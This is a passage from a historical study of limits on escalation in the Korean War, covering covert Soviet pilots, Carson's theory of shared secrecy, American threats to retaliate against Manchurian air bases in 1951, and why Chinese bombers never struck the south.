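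The clash also shows the limits of Moscow's caution. The ban on flying over the sea applied to the disguised pilots in Manchuria, but Soviet commanders were willing to attack over water with undisguised aircraft when American carriers came close to Vladivostok. At least four Soviet deaths in one afternoon did not lead to a wider war, which suggests that both governments could tolerate a direct clash as long as neither had to answer for it in public.

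### Carson's theory of shared secrecy

Washington's silence about the Soviet pilots is harder to explain than Stalin's secrecy, because governments at war usually gain by exposing what the enemy is doing. Exposure could have embarrassed Moscow, which professed to oppose foreign interference in Korea. The political scientist Austin Carson proposed an explanation in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on the Korean air war, and extended it to other wars in *Secret Wars* (2018).

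Carson argues that when one side in a limited war openly breaks a limit, two things push the war towards escalation. First, hawks among the other country's voters or elite demand retaliation, and a leader who would rather hold back may be unable to resist them. Second, the two governments may misread each other, because each tends to assume the worst and an open violation looks like evidence that the rival no longer cares about limits.

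A secret violation eases both problems, even though the rival's intelligence services nearly always discover it. The rival's leaders learn what has happened but their public does not, so the leaders can choose their response. As Winter-Levy (2019) explains in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, hiding the violation also shows that the intervening state cares enough to fight but is restrained enough to avoid an open provocation.

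The government that discovers the secret must then decide whether to publish it. If it does, it gains a propaganda victory but invites pressure at home that it may not be able to control. In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson*, Carson added that exposure would also suggest to the rival that the exposer "doesn't care much about those limits". If both governments want to avoid a larger war, both do better by staying silent. Carson calls this "tacit collusion", meaning cooperation that is mostly unspoken and seldom involves an actual arrangement.

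Carson borrows an image from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. The great powers fight a limited war on the frontstage, in view of their publics, and exceed its limits backstage, where only the other performers can see them. The image also helps explain "open secrets", interventions that newspapers have exposed but governments still refuse to admit. Carson argues that even a hollow denial is useful, because the government shows its rival that it still wants the war contained.

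The declassified American records that Carson uses for Korea show that officials foresaw covert Soviet and Chinese involvement and then tracked the casualties it caused. The CIA estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved in the war and that they flew more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. This estimate is close to the size of the corps in Soviet accounts, so Washington's silence can't be explained by its underestimating Soviet involvement.

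The July 1952 estimate supports the part of Carson's theory about signals. Its drafters observed that the Kremlin had "sought to limit its own role in the Korean war" and concluded that it appeared to want to avoid a global war. But they could have learned as much from where Soviet pilots did not fly, so it is hard to tell how much the disguise added to the signal.

### Other reasons for silence

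Protecting intelligence sources was also a serious motive for American secrecy. Hatch and Benson describe how American listeners gave their country's pilots intercepted Soviet instructions disguised as "radar plots". The pilots shot down many more MiGs for each aircraft they lost when they had this source than when they did not. American codebreakers had recently learned how easily they could lose such a source. In 1948 they lost access to one Soviet cipher system after another because William Weisband, an agent inside the American service, had revealed that the Americans were reading them. If officials had quoted Soviet controllers in public, Moscow might have closed off this source too.

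The need to protect sources explains why Washington hid how it knew about the Soviet pilots, but only partly why it kept silent about them. American airmen heard Russian on the radio, and officials knew that China had no trained fighter pilots in 1950. Truman could have cited this evidence to accuse Moscow without mentioning an intercept. After the Oriskany fight, the navy could probably have pointed to the direction the MiGs came from, since radar had picked them up on their way to the carriers. But the need to protect sources explains better than Carson's theory why the records stayed closed for decades after the armistice, when a public outcry could no longer have widened the war.

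Domestic politics is harder to separate from fear of escalation, because the two motives often lead to the same decision. Many earlier scholars argued that democratic leaders hide military action from a public that would oppose it. This does not fit Washington's silence about the Soviet pilots, since the pressure on Truman came from people who wanted to fight harder. But he also had a selfish reason to stay silent, because admitting that Soviet pilots were killing Americans would have forced him to explain why he was not responding.

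In Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), the political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that Carson's book portrays leaders as concerned mostly with the national interest and hardly at all with their own survival in office. She points out that secrecy can hurt a democratic leader, who may look passive against a threat or suffer when the secret leaks. Carson replied that starting a very large war is seldom a good way to stay in power, so a leader's political interest and the national interest usually coincide. That seems right for Truman, but it also means we cannot tell from his silence which of the two motivated him.

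Another reviewer, John Schuessler, sees a tension in the theory. If a great-power war would be disastrous for everyone, he asks, why would hawks have so much influence, and why would rivals find it so hard to convey that they want to avoid one? He suspects that the powers hid these interventions largely because the stakes were moderate and they could accept losing the wars, and he doubts that they would do the same in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Korea fits his suggestion well, since the Joint Chiefs called it a "strategically unimportant area" in November 1950. Carson answered that leaders can all want to avoid a large war and still fear stumbling into one through a series of retaliations that nobody planned.

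Dan Reiter, the third reviewer, emphasises that an intervention can stay secret only if the fighting requires a fairly small force. In October 1950 China needed a huge army to drive the Americans back, so it could not hide its intervention, although it called its soldiers volunteers. On this view, the Soviet Union could fight in secret partly because it needed only a few hundred fighter aircraft.

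Schuessler counts Carson's explanation as right, in both outcome and process, for 12 of the 16 interventions in the book. In Korea, the evidence for it is stronger for Washington than for Moscow. Stalin disguised his pilots from the start, before American leaders had decided whether to keep his secret, and there is no sign that he would have dropped the disguise if they had exposed him. Washington asked for nothing in return for its silence. "Collusion" may therefore be too strong a word, because each government had its own reason to hide the Soviet pilots' involvement, though each gained from the other's silence.

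### The effect on the sanctuaries

Soviet regiments shared the airfield at Antung with Chinese ones. If Truman's administration had disclosed this, its critics would have had a powerful argument for bombing the airfield, since Soviet pilots were using it to kill Americans and the president would not let his air force hit back. Intercepts had revealed Soviet control of the fighters some weeks before the Senate hearings on MacArthur's dismissal opened in May 1951. Senators at those hearings complained of one-sided limits.

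For officials who knew about the Soviet airmen at Antung, their presence was also a reason not to bomb the base. A raid would have killed Soviet airmen on the ground at a base they had orders to defend. Stalin would then have had to choose between accepting the loss and fighting the United States more openly. Secrecy also kept the Soviet presence out of the public argument for bombing. Nobody can measure how much either effect mattered, because Washington had ruled out attacks on Manchuria before any Soviet pilot fought there.

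The disguise also protected the UN Command's rear areas, though Stalin had no reason to want this. His pilots were the best on the Communist side and did most of its air fighting, but he would not risk the capture of even one, so they stayed away from the southern ports, the supply ships and the front line. This sanctuary needed no bargain because it rested on Stalin's separate interest in hiding his pilots, and it would have lasted as long as he wanted to hide them, whatever the Americans did about Antung.

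Carson acknowledges that shared secrecy may encourage intervention, because a government that expects its rival to keep quiet runs less risk by intervening. The Soviet Union more than doubled the crews it sent into combat in 1951, and American airmen suffered as a result. Washington's silence may have encouraged this, but Moscow also had more direct evidence of American restraint. The British diplomats Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess, who were Soviet spies, and some of their colleagues had given Moscow details of the orders that kept American commanders from carrying the war into China or the Soviet Union. If those reports reached Stalin, he did not have to infer the limits from Washington's silence. Maclean and Burgess fled to the Soviet Union in May 1951, while the Senate was still debating whether to keep those limits.

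## The threat to retaliate and the quarrel over Manchuria in 1951

Truman's advisers had disagreed in November 1950 about threatening Manchuria, but by the end of January 1951 they had agreed on a policy. The United States would leave Chinese territory alone unless large air attacks on the UN army came from there or China struck American forces outside Korea, in which case it would retaliate. American officials spent the spring explaining this to their allies, but it is much less certain that the enemy ever heard of it.

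### The assurance prepared for Pleven

René Pleven, the French prime minister, visited Washington on 29 and 30 January, while the United States was asking the United Nations to brand China an aggressor. Several governments feared that such a resolution would widen the war. Pleven worried that Chinese divisions might also intervene in Indochina, where France had 162,000 soldiers fighting a communist-led movement.

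Korean War Online's *The United Nations Strike Back*, a chapter of the army's history, summarises the answer that the State Department drafted for Truman. He could promise that the United States would keep trying to confine the fighting to Korea and would not treat the resolution as permission to attack China. But the United States reserved the right to protect the troops under its command. It would bomb Manchurian bases if large-scale air attacks on those troops came from them, and it would take "counteraction" if China attacked American forces outside Korea. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the draft.

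These conditions were much closer to reciprocity than Washington's orders of 1950, because they made the safety of the Manchurian airfields depend on what the enemy did. They were also vague. The draft did not define "large-scale", and MiGs from Manchuria were already attacking American aircraft without triggering the threatened retaliation.

Truman put it differently when he met Pleven. The State Department's *United States Minutes of the First Meeting* (1951) record him saying that if the Soviets threw their air force against American troops, the United States would feel free to act as it saw fit. They do not record him mentioning Manchurian bases. Soviet pilots were already fighting near the Yalu. Washington did not retaliate when it obtained good evidence of this in the spring, which suggests that the threat concerned attacks on the army and its rear, as the draft said.

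Planning continued after Pleven left. The State Department's *U.S. Policy Toward Bombing Chinese Bases In China and Manchuria* (1951), a memorandum of 28 February, considered what to do if considerable air power supported the next Chinese offensive. Under the plan in another State Department paper from 1951, American aircraft would attack the bases in Manchuria and China from which enemy aircraft had taken off, and the anti-aircraft guns around them, but would spare Port Arthur and Dairen. Bradley told the Senate that four Soviet divisions were stationed near those two ports, so the plan still left Soviet troops a sanctuary.

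### The authority that MacArthur never received

On 5 April the Joint Chiefs urged immediate preparations for air and naval action against mainland China (*New Direction, New Policy*, Korean War Online). They also wanted to know quickly how far the allies would support such action. The next day Bradley and Admiral Sherman met Sir Oliver Franks, the British ambassador, and Lord Tedder, the air marshal who headed Britain's military mission in Washington. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, recorded the meeting in *Memorandum of Conversation* (Nitze, 1951).

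Bradley brought a chart showing about 800 aircraft on some 90 airfields in North Korea, Manchuria and northern China. Tedder said that British intelligence roughly agreed, though fewer of the aircraft might be fit to fly. Franks gave the impression that his government suspected the Americans of exaggerating. Bradley then read out a directive for retaliation. He wanted Marshall, Acheson and Truman to approve it in advance, so that the Joint Chiefs could issue it as soon as they judged that the enemy had launched the attack described in it.

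Truman and the two departments approved the authority on 6 or 7 April, but nobody told MacArthur before Truman dismissed him on 11 April. The most likely reason is that officials distrusted him. He had been arguing in public for attacks on China, and officials who wanted to hold the threat in reserve had good reason not to tell him about the authority.

General Matthew Ridgway succeeded MacArthur and began with only the prohibitions he inherited, including those on Chinese territory, Rashin and the Yalu power stations. He himself then barred his air and naval commanders from operating within 20 miles of Soviet territory or three miles of Chinese territory except in support of UN operations. He warned all his principal commanders that the fighting might spread and "lead to a world-wide conflagration".

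On 1 May the Joint Chiefs sent Ridgway a directive that allowed him, under certain conditions, to attack air bases in Manchuria and China. If China struck American forces outside Korea, in Japan for instance, he could retaliate against the mainland only with the Joint Chiefs' specific approval. Ridgway had proposed a draft that would have let him send forces across the Manchurian and Soviet borders if he thought it necessary. On 9 May he objected that he also needed authority to reconnoitre the airfields beforehand, but the Joint Chiefs made no immediate change. His airmen might therefore have had to bomb the airfields within hours of a surprise attack without having been allowed to photograph them first. Washington still held the decision to retaliate in February 1953, when a State Department telegram shows a later commander asking to make it himself.

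### Allied demands for a share in the decision

America's main allies accepted the principle of retaliation fairly readily, but they wanted a say in when to carry it out. Franks said on 6 April that British ministers answered to Parliament and would not lightly let the American Joint Chiefs decide for everyone. If the enemy attacked, he wanted a warning before any retaliation, endorsed by as many UN governments as possible. Sherman, who thought speed essential, asked whether they could give the warning before an attack instead. Tedder thought the important test was how much damage the enemy did, since air attacks often seemed worse at the time than they turned out to be.

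Nitze then asked about an attack on Japan. Franks could not speak for his government, but his personal feeling was "that would be it", and Nitze later told colleagues that Franks had meant general war. The British wanted time to assess the damage after a raid in Korea, but Franks seems to have thought that a raid on Japan would require no such assessment.

British caution came partly from a fear of losing American protection in Europe. The UK Cabinet's *Cabinet conclusions on China's intervention in the Korean War, 29 November 1950* (1950) record an argument that the United States would be less willing to defend Western Europe if Britain withdrew its support in the Far East. On this view, it was wisest to keep fighting in Korea and not attack beyond it. Truman had since assured Clement Attlee, the prime minister, that they would fight it out in Korea. The National Archives' *British policy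 on Korean War* (1951) shows that British officials were still relying on this promise in January 1951. *We Have Just About Had It* (2015) points out that the two countries cooperated very closely in battle during this dispute over strategy. An American aircraft carrier served under British command in February and March 1951.

The British attitude exasperated American officers. The State Department's *Memorandum on the Substance of Discussions* (1951) records Vandenberg saying at a meeting on 18 April that 800 aircraft could do heavy damage in four or five days. Dispersing the UN air forces and building new fields would take four or five months. Korea had about nine battalions of anti-aircraft guns, which he said was roughly what the enemy had around Antung alone. He argued that Britain might be able to sacrifice its one brigade, but the United States could not sacrifice nine divisions.

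Bradley thought Washington could decide within 30 minutes and, at the right time of day, get a British answer within about an hour and a half. He was willing to consult on those terms but not to wait 24 hours. Collins, the army chief of staff, said the United States would have to react even if the British refused. Nitze agreed that the United States must keep the right to decide, but warned that acting alone might affect its use of British bases in a general war.

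Acheson made the American case to Herbert Morrison, the British foreign secretary, in a letter that Britain's National Archives hold as *Text of Personal Message of 1st May*. He wrote that a major air attack would mean the enemy had decided to drive the UN army out "whatever the cost or consequences". Consulting London after such an attack, he argued, would take hours or even days while the army was in grave danger. He asked the allies to trust Washington to decide soberly, and thought that its conduct so far had earned their trust.

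*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Gifford) to the Secretary of State* (1951) records Morrison's reply of 4 May. The British Cabinet had agreed in principle to retaliatory bombing after a "material" air attack and had arranged to decide extremely quickly, but it could not give any foreign power carte blanche. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Rusk, 1951) records a similar Australian position. Australia assumed that Washington would do its utmost to consult it in advance, and it accepted attacks only on Manchurian bases from which enemy aircraft had come, not on Soviet territory. It also wanted retaliation only if the enemy's attack was massive enough to "seriously endanger" the UN forces. A few night raids on an airfield would probably not have met that test, so the threat was better suited to deterring a crippling attack than occasional harassment.

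### What Moscow and Beijing could have known

A threat can deter only an enemy who knows of it or expects it. Franks and Sherman had discussed a warning, but the records of the talks that followed in April and May contain no mention of anyone delivering one. Moscow may have heard of the threat from its spies Maclean and Burgess, since London had been discussing retaliation for weeks before they fled, but an explanation should not rest on that possibility.

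The public evidence pointed mostly to American reluctance. On 18 April Rusk told the Joint Chiefs about an editorial on MacArthur's dismissal in Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper, which he read as saying, in effect, that the United States was not going to attack China. Acheson testified that bombing the Manchurian bases carried "the gravest risk" of spreading the war, as The Press (1951) reported in New Zealand on 7 June. According to Time, Vandenberg opposed bombing across the Yalu for the present but said he might favour it "tomorrow, a month from now, or six months from now". A careful reader in Beijing could have concluded that Washington did not want to bomb Manchuria but might change its mind. The public evidence did not show that Washington had linked the decision to heavy air attacks from China.

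The condition became public in February 1952, through a dispute between British parties rather than as a warning to the enemy. The Labour opposition had moved a censure motion in the House of Commons accusing Winston Churchill, prime minister again, of encouraging a wider war. Churchill answered by revealing what Labour had agreed to in office. Time's *Great Britain Tory Triumph* quotes him as saying that "in the event of heavy air attacks from bases in China", Morrison had promised British support for action beyond Korea. Churchill added that in September 1951 Labour had accepted more limited American proposals, to apply if the armistice talks failed, without insisting on prior consultation.

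Morrison replied that the discussions had concerned only attacks on UN troops from airfields over the border (Hansard, 1952). He said this was very different from a widespread war with China, and that Britain had required consultation because people could wrongly believe that an attack had happened. His defence made the condition even clearer to anyone who followed the debate. By then the pattern of sparing Pusan and Japan was more than a year old, so this disclosure cannot explain how it began. Chinese and Soviet leaders could have guessed earlier that heavy raids on the UN army would lead to the bombing of Manchuria. If they did, ordinary prudence did more to deter them than Washington's condition.

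### MacArthur's case against the sanctuary

On 11 February 1951 MacArthur told General Maxwell Taylor, the army's head of operations, that unless he could strike the Manchurian bases, his ground forces "cannot with safety attempt major operations in North Korea". He thought the Chinese had lost their chance of a decisive victory, but could resume the offensive and force him back as long as their base remained immune from attack. In a speech to Congress on 19 April, after his dismissal, he said that "in war, there is no substitute for victory" (quoted in Austin Academics' lecture slides, *The Central Question*).

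The fighting that spring supported his point about the initiative. On 22 April the Chinese opened a great offensive and sent some 337,000 men towards Seoul. The UN army stopped them, and in early May the Chinese fell back to recover. Intelligence officers estimated that another 750,000 Chinese soldiers were across the Yalu, where American aircraft could not attack them. On 16 May the enemy attacked again. UN troops could inflict terrible losses in each battle, but they also lost men, while the Chinese could rest, keep their main reserve intact and choose the date of the next battle.

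His argument was even stronger when applied to the air war. American orders barred US bombers from attacking most of the airfields where the 800 aircraft that worried the Joint Chiefs had assembled. Under the conditional threat, the UN Command could strike back only after it was attacked, and Vandenberg believed that the first attack could be severe. The sanctuary also made it much safer for the Soviet air force to train in Korea. Vandenberg complained on 18 April that it was sending one unit after another through Korea to gain experience, as it had done in the Spanish Civil War.

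MacArthur's forecasts, however, had been poor. He had insisted that he must bomb China to stay in Korea at all, but by February he was saying that he must do so to operate in the north. In November he had predicted that bombing Manchuria would almost certainly bring in the Soviet Union, yet at the Senate hearings he argued that the air force could take on China without weakening its ability to check the Soviet Union.

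MacArthur's proposals were closer to official policy than the quarrel suggests. On 17 May Truman approved a policy that required the Joint Chiefs to plan a blockade, military operations against China and the use of Chinese Nationalist troops from Formosa (now Taiwan), all of which MacArthur had recommended. These measures were to be ready in case China attacked outside Korea or forced the UN army to leave. MacArthur wanted to use them at once to win the war. To justify that, he had to show that the United States would gain more by bombing Manchuria than it would lose once the enemy stopped holding back.

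### The secret testimony

Marshall and the Joint Chiefs told the senators in closed hearings that the United States would lose more. Officials considered most of this testimony too sensitive to publish and deleted it from the transcripts that the committees released each day. Newspapers could report Bradley's warning about "the wrong war", but not the detailed evidence of American weaknesses, which Smithsonian magazine later published from the declassified record.

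Hours before testifying, Marshall had asked the Joint Chiefs what would happen to the army if the United States bombed Manchuria and if it did not. They generally thought the troops gained more from being spared air attack than they lost by leaving the Manchurian bases alone. Marshall explained that Korea had few runways of the necessary length and that aircraft stood on them "wing-tip to wing-tip". The army could also move its reserves with practically no restriction. Vandenberg said Pusan was very important, and added that the navy could shell the coast, fly from carriers and land troops without interference from the Chinese air force.

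Collins gave the senators the example of X Corps, which was cut off from the rest of the army and dependent on the north-east port of Hungnam when MacArthur first asked to bomb across the frontier. It had to leave by sea in December 1950. Collins said that the Joint Chiefs had been "dreadfully afraid" that bombing Manchuria would provoke Soviet air attacks, and possibly submarine attacks, on the evacuation. Troops leaving such a port in commercial ships were extremely vulnerable, and he thought the risk much too great.

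Bradley agreed that it would be "a very serious situation" if the 85 or so Soviet submarines near Korea entered the war. If the Soviet Union used them together with its air force and its half a million troops in the Far East, the United States might struggle to supply its army in Korea, or even to evacuate it. He told the committee, "We are fighting under rather favorable rules for ourselves."

Vandenberg said the United States had "a shoestring air force". The Korean War was using 80 to 85 percent of American tactical air strength and between a fifth and a quarter of the strategic bomber force. He said that even four times as many air groups as were then in Korea would be "a drop in the bucket" over China.

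These officers were defending a policy against a famous general, so they had every reason to stress its advantages. But their fear of air attack was genuine, because they had said much the same among themselves on 18 April, when they had no senators to persuade. Their testimony also combines two different reasons for restraint. Crowded airfields, Pusan and Hungnam gave them reason to fear losing the enemy's restraint, which supports the view that the restraint was reciprocal. The shortage of aircraft would have been a reason not to bomb China even if no enemy bomber could reach Pusan. The shortage was also temporary, which may be why Vandenberg would not rule out bombing later.

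The deletions hid the UN Command's exact weaknesses from the Communist forces, but they also hid how highly Washington valued Communist restraint, so the testimony could do less to support a tacit bargain. In his Smithsonian article, the historian H. W. Brands argues that the secret evidence led Republican senators to drift away from MacArthur. The senators never gave their reasons, so this is an inference, though a reasonable one.

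### The argument that Washington missed its chance

Some later critics accepted that bombing China would have been dangerous but thought Washington had been too cautious inside Korea. General James Van Fleet, who commanded the Eighth Army, the main UN ground force, made this argument publicly in 1953, and the strategists Bernard Brodie and Henry Kissinger developed it. They argued that the army could have kept advancing after the Chinese defeat of May 1951 and obtained better armistice terms. One plan was to reach the narrow neck of the peninsula, in North Korea, supported by landings from the sea. These critics thought American leaders had overrated the danger that such an advance would widen the war.

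The enemy's poor condition supports them. Ridgway reported on 30 May that the UN army had taken nearly 10,000 prisoners in the recent fighting, and that captured Chinese described eating grass and roots because their rations had run out. He expected the military situation to offer "optimum advantages" for diplomacy over the next 60 days. Soviet pilots also had orders to stay away from UN-held ground, so Stalin was more cautious than Washington could safely assume. Stopping also had drawbacks. *Davy Crockett and the Boy Scouts* (2024) argues that decisions about mobilisation, the draft and troop rotation had so weakened the Eighth Army by late 1952 that it could no longer put military pressure on China and North Korea. American leaders then publicly proposed escalation. If the paper is right, caution in 1951 may have increased the danger later.

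The Joint Chiefs had military reasons for limiting the advance as well. They had no major reinforcements to send, and the Chinese had large reserves in North Korea and Manchuria. Each mile north made it easier for the enemy to supply its troops and brought the UN army closer to the aircraft based in Manchuria. But the air force did not regard every further advance as reckless, since in April Vandenberg had been willing to accept a line that reached Wonsan, on the east coast. On 5 April, six days before MacArthur's dismissal, the Joint Chiefs had already written that the Korean problem could not be resolved satisfactorily "by military action alone". This weakens the argument of some critics that the political storm over the dismissal mattered more. Domestic politics may still have influenced the June decision against landings further north.

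The risk also changed during the year. In a lecture published by the US National Archives, the historian William Stueck says the war could have become regional or global at any moment in the winter of 1950–51, but was relatively static by early summer. Washington's fear of escalation could therefore have been justified in January but excessive by June.

Even if the critics are right about June, their case does little to support MacArthur's. An advance to the neck would have taken place entirely inside Korea, so its success would not have shown how Stalin would respond to a raid on Antung. If MacArthur was right that the army could not operate safely at the neck while the Manchurian bases survived, the advance would also have increased the pressure to bomb them.

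## Why Communist forces did not bomb the south, Japan or shipping

In May 1951, Bradley and Vandenberg told the Senate that China had not used its aircraft against UN troops or ports. At the time, Chinese soldiers were finishing four airfields in North Korea so that their air force could join the fighting. Mao had approved direct air support for his army five months earlier. Zhang (2002) uses Chinese and Soviet records in *China, the Soviet Union, and the Korean War* to explain why that support never came and why China later kept its bombers out of the south.

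### The Chinese air plan of December 1950

China had two fighter divisions, one regiment of bombers and one of ground-attack aircraft when its troops entered Korea, about 200 combat aircraft in all. Air force leaders met on 30 October 1950 to decide how to use them. They agreed to avoid a war of attrition, which the Americans would win, and to save their aircraft for concentrated attacks at well-chosen moments.

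They considered two ways of doing this. The air force could stay at bases in China and fight American aircraft over Korea from there, or it could move into Korea and support the army directly. The second course would help the troops more, but China might lose its whole air force, as North Korea had lost its own to the Americans in about a month. Peng Dehuai, who commanded the Chinese troops in Korea, wanted direct support. Mao was inclined to caution, but on 4 December he agreed.

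Premier Zhou Enlai (Chou En-lai in the older spelling) set out the details in a memorandum of 12 December. In January and February 1951, four regiments with 120 MiG-15s would protect the supply route from the Chinese border to Anju, north of Pyongyang. By mid-April the force would grow to twelve regiments and about 360 aircraft. Six regiments would fly fighters, two would fly Il-10 ground-attack aircraft, and four would fly Tu-2 propeller-driven light bombers. By the end of 1951 China hoped to have about 1,300 military aircraft, including seven regiments of bombers.

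As Zhang describes it, this was a plan to attack UN troops as soon as China could, whether or not the Americans continued to spare Manchuria. The plan depended on airfields closer to the front, because the MiG-15 could fight no more than about 150 miles from its base and the Il-10 also had a short range. In January 1951 the front lay south of Seoul, far beyond the reach of either aircraft from China.

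### The airfield campaign

On 1 March 1951 Mao told Stalin that he planned to send ten air regiments in April and May but could not find a single usable airfield in Korea. The ground was still frozen. A worse problem was that China could not build airfields without fighters to protect the builders, and could not base fighters in Korea without airfields. Stalin agreed to move Soviet fighter units into Korea and to supply metal runway strips and anti-aircraft guns.

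The allies then disagreed about how many airfields to build at first. Zhou wanted to start with two for one Soviet division, whose fighters could protect work on the rest. The Soviet advisers doubted that one division could hold out alone and insisted on building four at once. Zhou estimated that four would take 96,000 days of labour. Peng did not want to give up soldiers who had just suffered a serious defeat, and the North Koreans did not send the men they had promised. China eventually put whole divisions to work and used about two million days of labour and 30,000 tons of cement.

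Eleven Chinese and eight Soviet anti-aircraft regiments guarded the airfields, which left many targets along the army's supply lines poorly defended. UN aircraft still attacked the airfields 72 times, and about a third of their bombs hit the runways, taxiways or nearby facilities. When workers finished the last airfield in late July, the Chinese realised that the Soviet air force could not use the new bases, because they were too far from China for aircraft based there to help defend them. Beijing postponed its air force's entry until September and planned three more airfields closer to the border. Peng had to cancel a new offensive for which he had counted on 22 air regiments.

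Shortages of aircraft and trained pilots added to the delay. Three Chinese divisions flew the MiG-9, an older jet that their commanders thought could not match American fighters. Stalin gave China 375 MiG-15s to replace the MiG-9s, but he grew impatient with how long retraining took. In June he told Mao that it was "absolutely necessary" to start moving at least eight Chinese fighter divisions to the front, and warned him against producing "paper pilots". When the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing called Chinese leaders too cautious, Zhou replied that China could bear huge losses of soldiers but would not sacrifice its newly built air force.

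In November 1951 Stalin was still pressing Mao to use bases inside Korea, but in December Beijing gave up the plan for ground support and decided to fight only from airfields in China. Uiju, on the Korean bank of the Yalu, was a small exception. American intelligence had detected MiG-15s there in November. But in July 1953 the U.S. Air Force's final survey of North Korean airfields still listed those at Pyongyang, Saamcham, Namsi and Taechon as unusable.

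The UN army thus owed much of its freedom from air attack in 1951 to its own bombers, operating where Washington let them bomb freely. Bradley and Vandenberg were right that Chinese aircraft had not attacked the front, but wrong if they took this as evidence that China had chosen to spare it. Mao and Peng wanted to attack the front from the air and were committing scarce labour and guns to make that possible.

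### The bombers that Beijing held back

The Tu-2 could reach South Korea from bases in China, so the airfield campaign does not explain why it stayed away. In the spring of 1951 Beijing assigned two bomber divisions to the war. Zhang gives their main targets as American warships off the North Korean coast and the airfields at Seoul.

In late September American listeners learned that 20 Tu-2s were to move from Nanking to Liaoyang, in southern Manchuria, which brought Pusan within range of Chinese bombers based in Manchuria for the first time. By early November China had gathered all its known light bombers, about 100 Tu-2s, in Manchuria. The commanders of the two bomber divisions had just visited Antung, and the US Air Force suspected they were discussing an attack.

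The attack came on 6 November, when about eleven twin-engined aircraft bombed a UN-held island off the north-west coast of Korea. The UN Command used several such islands for radar and intelligence posts. A second raid, on 30 November, went badly. The CIA (1951) reported that an intercepted message from the day before had mentioned nine Tu-2s, but American F-86 pilots said they met 30 bombers escorted by 16 MiGs just south of the Yalu. They claimed to have shot down nine bombers and one jet.

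These losses occurred close to Antung, where the bombers had a jet escort. They would have had no escort over Seoul, which was beyond the MiGs' range, so a daylight raid there could have been a disaster. But darkness offered some protection, which is why American B-29s had switched to night bombing over north-western Korea.

On 8 February 1952 three Tu-2s were ready to attack Kimpo airfield, near Seoul. According to a Chinese biography of an air force general, which Zhang cites in an endnote, Zhou called off the mission from Beijing a few minutes before take-off. If the biography is right, this is the clearest evidence that Communist forces held back by choice, because the aircraft had a target within range and a political leader stopped them.

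The bombers began to leave Manchuria soon afterwards. American intercepts show that eleven Tu-2s were due to fly from Mukden to an airfield north-west of Nanking on 14 February. The CIA noted that the type had "seldom appeared in combat" apart from one costly island raid. Zhang writes that all the bomber units were gradually released from March. By the summer American analysts knew of only one regiment still within range of the front, and it was due to leave Liaoyang on 31 July. The CIA (1952) estimated in August that there were about 260 light bombers in China and Manchuria, so China had not run out of them.

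### Kim Il Sung's requests and Stalin's reply

The North Koreans wanted to use those bombers. After American aircraft destroyed their power stations in June 1952 and raided Pyongyang heavily on 11 July, Kim Il Sung appealed to both of his allies on 16 July. *Ciphered Telegram No. 21646 from Mao Zedong to Filippov* (Mao, 1952) relayed Kim's request to Stalin, whose cover name was Filippov. Kim asked for trained bomber units to fly deep into enemy territory at night and attack airfields, warehouses and barracks. He argued that the enemy would keep bombing as long as the Communist side defended itself passively.

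The Soviet ambassador, Razuvaev (1952), forwarded a message from Kim to Stalin in *Ciphered Telegram No. 502597*. Kim, whose air force had no bombers, said that 40 North Korean crews would soon finish training on the Tu-2 bomber in the Soviet Union. He asked for them to be sent home with aircraft so that they could fight at once.

Zhou raised the matter less forcefully with Stalin in Moscow on 20 August. The Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between I.V. Stalin and Zhou Enlai* (1952) record him saying that the Koreans wanted advice on whether to start bombing South Korea and were not sure it was right. Stalin answered that the air force belonged to the state and that "Chinese volunteers should not use state planes". When Zhou mentioned Kim's interest in a new ground offensive, Stalin said there should be no offensives of any kind during armistice talks.

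Stalin gave Kim his reasons on 4 September, with Zhou and Peng present. He said that if China used its aircraft, everyone could say that its troops "are no longer volunteers but government troops", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation between Stalin, Kim Il Sung, Pak Heon-yeong* (1952). He thought it would be a disadvantage to declare that China was waging war.

This argument did not match Stalin's earlier conduct. Chinese pilots had been flying MiGs over Korea since the autumn of 1951, and he had demanded eight Chinese fighter divisions at the front. He had not worried then that volunteers were using state aircraft. But a raid on Seoul would have been much more conspicuous than fighter patrols near the Yalu, and it could have disrupted the armistice talks, which were under way by 1952.

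Zhang attributes the refusal to Stalin's fear of escalation. The minutes do not record Stalin saying this, but it is a reasonable inference from his efforts to hide his own pilots. Zhang also points to cost. Moscow had promised weapons for 16 Chinese army divisions in 1951 but had delivered enough for only four by April 1952. A bigger war would have brought more requests for weapons. Judging by the minutes, Stalin also seems to have been fairly content with the war as it was. Zhou told him that Mao thought continuing the war kept the United States from preparing for a new world war, and Stalin agreed.

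Stalin did not object to his allies having bombers. He told Kim that North Korea needed its own aircraft, and near the end of the September meeting he offered one division of jet bombers to North Korea and another to China, which Kim and Zhou accepted. American listeners had already heard what seemed to be North Korean fighter pilots practising to escort bombers.

In early October Kim sent his chief of staff, Nam Il, to the joint air headquarters at Antung to ask whether the Chinese air force could bomb Seoul. The commander there, Nie Fengzhi, had no authority from Beijing to agree. He could only let North Korean pilots go on harassing the UN forces at night in small biplanes.

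The jet bombers began to arrive that autumn. By early December American analysts had counted 42 twin-jet Il-28s at one Manchurian airfield. The CIA's *Introduction of IL-28 Aircraft Into the Chinese Communist Air Force* (1952) judged that the Communists could, for the first time in the war, make sizeable daylight strikes on UN forces in Korea, in the surrounding waters and in Japan. It quoted a forecast that the bombers could be ready for a campaign at any time after the end of January 1953. An American national intelligence estimate covering the period through 1953 put their number at about 100. None of them attacked before the armistice in July.

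China's jet bombers arrived in the autumn of 1952, but Communist forces' restraint lasted until the armistice, about eight months later. This is the closest thing to a test of the theory that China held back only because it lacked the means. The test is imperfect because Stalin died in March 1953 and the armistice talks then moved towards an agreement, which gave everyone a new reason to avoid a dramatic raid.

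### The attacks that did take place

North Korea attacked whatever it could reach. On 10 July 1950, four of its fighters waited until American patrols had left to refuel, then bombed and strafed an American infantry regiment at Chongju (Warnock, 2000, *The U.S. Air Force's First War*). Nine days later, American jets destroyed 15 aircraft on the ground near Pyongyang, and by 20 July North Korean air opposition had almost disappeared.

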